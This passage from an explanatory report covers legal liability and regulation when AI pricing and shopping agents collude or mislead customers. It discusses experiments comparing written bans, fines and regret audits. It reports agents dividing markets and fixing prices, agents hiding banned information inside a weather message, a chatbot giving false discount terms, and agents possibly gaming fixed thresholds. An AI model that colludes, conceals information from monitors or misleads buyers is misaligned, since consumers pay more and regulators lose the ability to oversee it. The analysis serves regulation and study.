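### Agents that exchange messages

Two agents that settle on a price by message have done what human cartels do, but a court would still have to decide whether their owners are responsible. In another 2016 case, the European Court of Justice held that a firm is responsible for an outside contractor's collusion if it controlled the contractor, if it knew of the plan and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk. An agent works under its owner's instructions, so a court might well treat it like an employee. If the court didn't, the published experiments would still make it harder for the owner to claim that the collusion was unforeseeable. Prompers, Ford and Plötz, lawyers at Linklaters, conclude that a firm can't escape liability just because an algorithm made the decision.

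Detection may be harder than assigning blame. The CMA mentions an experiment in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a message about the weather. Agents may also bargain in private, for example over the last seat on a plane, which leaves no public price for an authority to check, according to an article on PYMNTS. A company can record every message its agents send, which is much easier than secretly filming executives in a hotel room, but merchants have little reason to keep incriminating records unless the law requires it.

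### Who answers for an agent's lies

Consumer law is easier to apply, because a claim can be unlawful without any conspiracy. According to the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for an agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplied it. Penalties can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and the business may also have to compensate customers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important, without having to prove intent.

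A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages.

A merchant who trained a model on sales alone, as El and Zou did, could be liable if the model described a plastic watch case as silicone. Criminal fraud, however, usually requires intent, and the merchant may not know what the agent is writing. Liability also does little good if customers never discover the deception, as with unnecessary car repairs, or if the seller has closed its account and returned under another name.

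The customer's claim is normally against the merchant, who may then try to recover the money from the developer. New EU product liability rules cover software from 9 December 2026, but they compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a disappointing purchase. It is less clear who pays when a shopper's own agent buys something the shopper didn't ask for. In a research paper on agents, the CMA lists clear liability for such purchases among the safeguards a shopping service should have.

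### A written ban compared with fines

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared fines with the written ban that, as mentioned earlier, failed to reduce collusion. Two firms choose how much of two products to make, with the same costs as in the earlier example of market division ($40 a unit for a firm's cheaper product and $50 for the other). The price of each product is:

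price = 100 − total quantity ÷ 2

Competing firms would each make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other, so the cheaper product would make up 64% of each firm's output. The experiment used three models, alone and in mixed pairs, with 90 runs under each rule.

One group of agents had no rule, and the prompt for a second group banned collusion and market division. In the third group, a conventional program monitored the firms' output and shares of each product. It could warn a firm, then fine it 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspend it. The table shows how often market division was severe and the average share of output that the more specialised firm put into its main product. That share is calculated from the published measure of specialisation.

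| Rule | Runs with severe division | Output in main product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 of 90 | 82% |
| Written ban | 40 of 90 | 81% |
| Fines | 5 of 90 | 67% |

The ban seemed to help when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, but GPT-5 Mini agents divided the market more with the ban than without it. The CMA suggests that businesses consider putting explicit constraints against collusion in their agents' prompts. It also suggests testing how a prompt's wording affects the results, and the second suggestion has better support.

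A fine deters firms only if the expected penalty exceeds the extra profit from breaking the rule. A firm earns about $1,444 a round by competing and $1,800 if the two firms divide the market perfectly, a difference of $356. The lowest fine would take $630 of the $1,800, so dividing the market stops being profitable if the firm expects a fine in more than about 56% of rounds. At the highest fine rate, expecting a fine in 20% of rounds is enough.

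The agents may not have made this calculation. Those that faced fines also received a notice every round with their current status and advice on how to recover, while the other group's ban never changed. Some of the improvement could come from the advice, and testing a group that received the notices but paid no fines would show how much.

The fines also targeted the same signs of market division that the experiment counted as collusion, but those signs don't always mean that customers pay more. In the earlier experiment by Lin's group, one firm often made about 80 units of a product and the other about 5. Those quantities give a price of $57.50, below the competitive price of $63.33. The published profits don't show whether customers overpaid in the new experiment, because the "profit excess" of 26.63 without any rule compares the firms' profit over a whole run ($79,829) with their competitive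 profit in a single round ($2,889).

In a real market, such fines could also penalize a firm for being efficient. The rules offer no relief while one firm has more than about 77% of a product's sales. If one firm's costs were $40 and its rival's were $65, the lower-cost firm would win 89% of sales through ordinary competition. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds may encourage agents to game the rules.

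### Auditing a seller by its regret

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline et al., 2024) proposes using one seller's records to check its regret, the extra profit it could have made with different prices if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. In the standard pricing market, regret is zero at the competitive price and 0.075 a period at the monopoly price, where a seller could gain that much from its best price cut.

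The calculation deliberately ignores retaliation, so a seller that passes up a price cut for fear of a price war will have high regret.

The auditor's choice of alternative prices matters. Suppose two shops sell the same e-book, which costs nothing to copy, to 100 customers a week who each buy from the cheaper shop. The shops always charge the same price and split the customers evenly. Over eight weeks they charge $1 four times, $2 twice, $4 once and $8 once. These prices add up to $20, so each shop earns 50 × $20 = $1,000.

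No single price would have earned more. A shop that always charged $7.99 would have won every customer in one week and none in the others, earning $799. At $3.99 it would have won two weeks and earned $798, and lower prices would also have earned about $800. A test based on the best single price would therefore show no regret. But if the shop had charged one cent less than it did each week, it would have earned nearly $2,000. Calibrated regret, a stricter measure, captures this loss by comparing what the seller earned at each price it used with what another price would have earned on the same occasions.

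Auditors also need to know what the seller would have earned at prices it didn't charge. If a program charges $9 on one randomly chosen day in twenty and $10 on the rest, sales on the $9 days indicate what it could have earned at $9 on the others. The original audit required the program to give every possible price some probability of being charged and to record those probabilities. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) relaxes the first requirement by calculating the highest regret consistent with the data, but the program still has to record the probabilities. Most LLM pricing agents post a single price and have no such record. The agents in the Bichler experiments that gave probabilities for possible prices would be easier to audit.

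A seller can also hide regret by overstating its costs. In the standard market, a seller charging the monopoly price would appear to have zero regret if it convinced the auditor that its cost was 1.53 instead of 1, because a seller with that cost would choose the same price. The refined version also found that an auditor who knows little about costs may miss high prices. But agents that set prices badly would fail the audit even if they were not colluding.

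### Which rules need access to the agent

| Rule or test | What an authority needs to see | Access to the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for dividing a market | Each firm's sales of each product | No |
| Regret audit | One seller's prices, sales, costs and recorded price chances | No, but the program must keep the records |
| RealPage settlement | Documents, staff, software code and how the models were trained | Yes |
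| Forced price cut in a copied market | A working copy of each agent, with its prompt and notes | Yes |

Market data are the easiest evidence to start with. The CMA already screens for algorithmic collusion and offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels. But firms rarely publish sales volumes, and in Tran and Yu's experiments, agents that punished price cuts charged the same price as agents that ignored them. An authority could screen public prices first and then demand copies of suspicious-looking agents. By then a merchant may have changed the prompt or switched models, so this would work only if merchants had to keep old versions.
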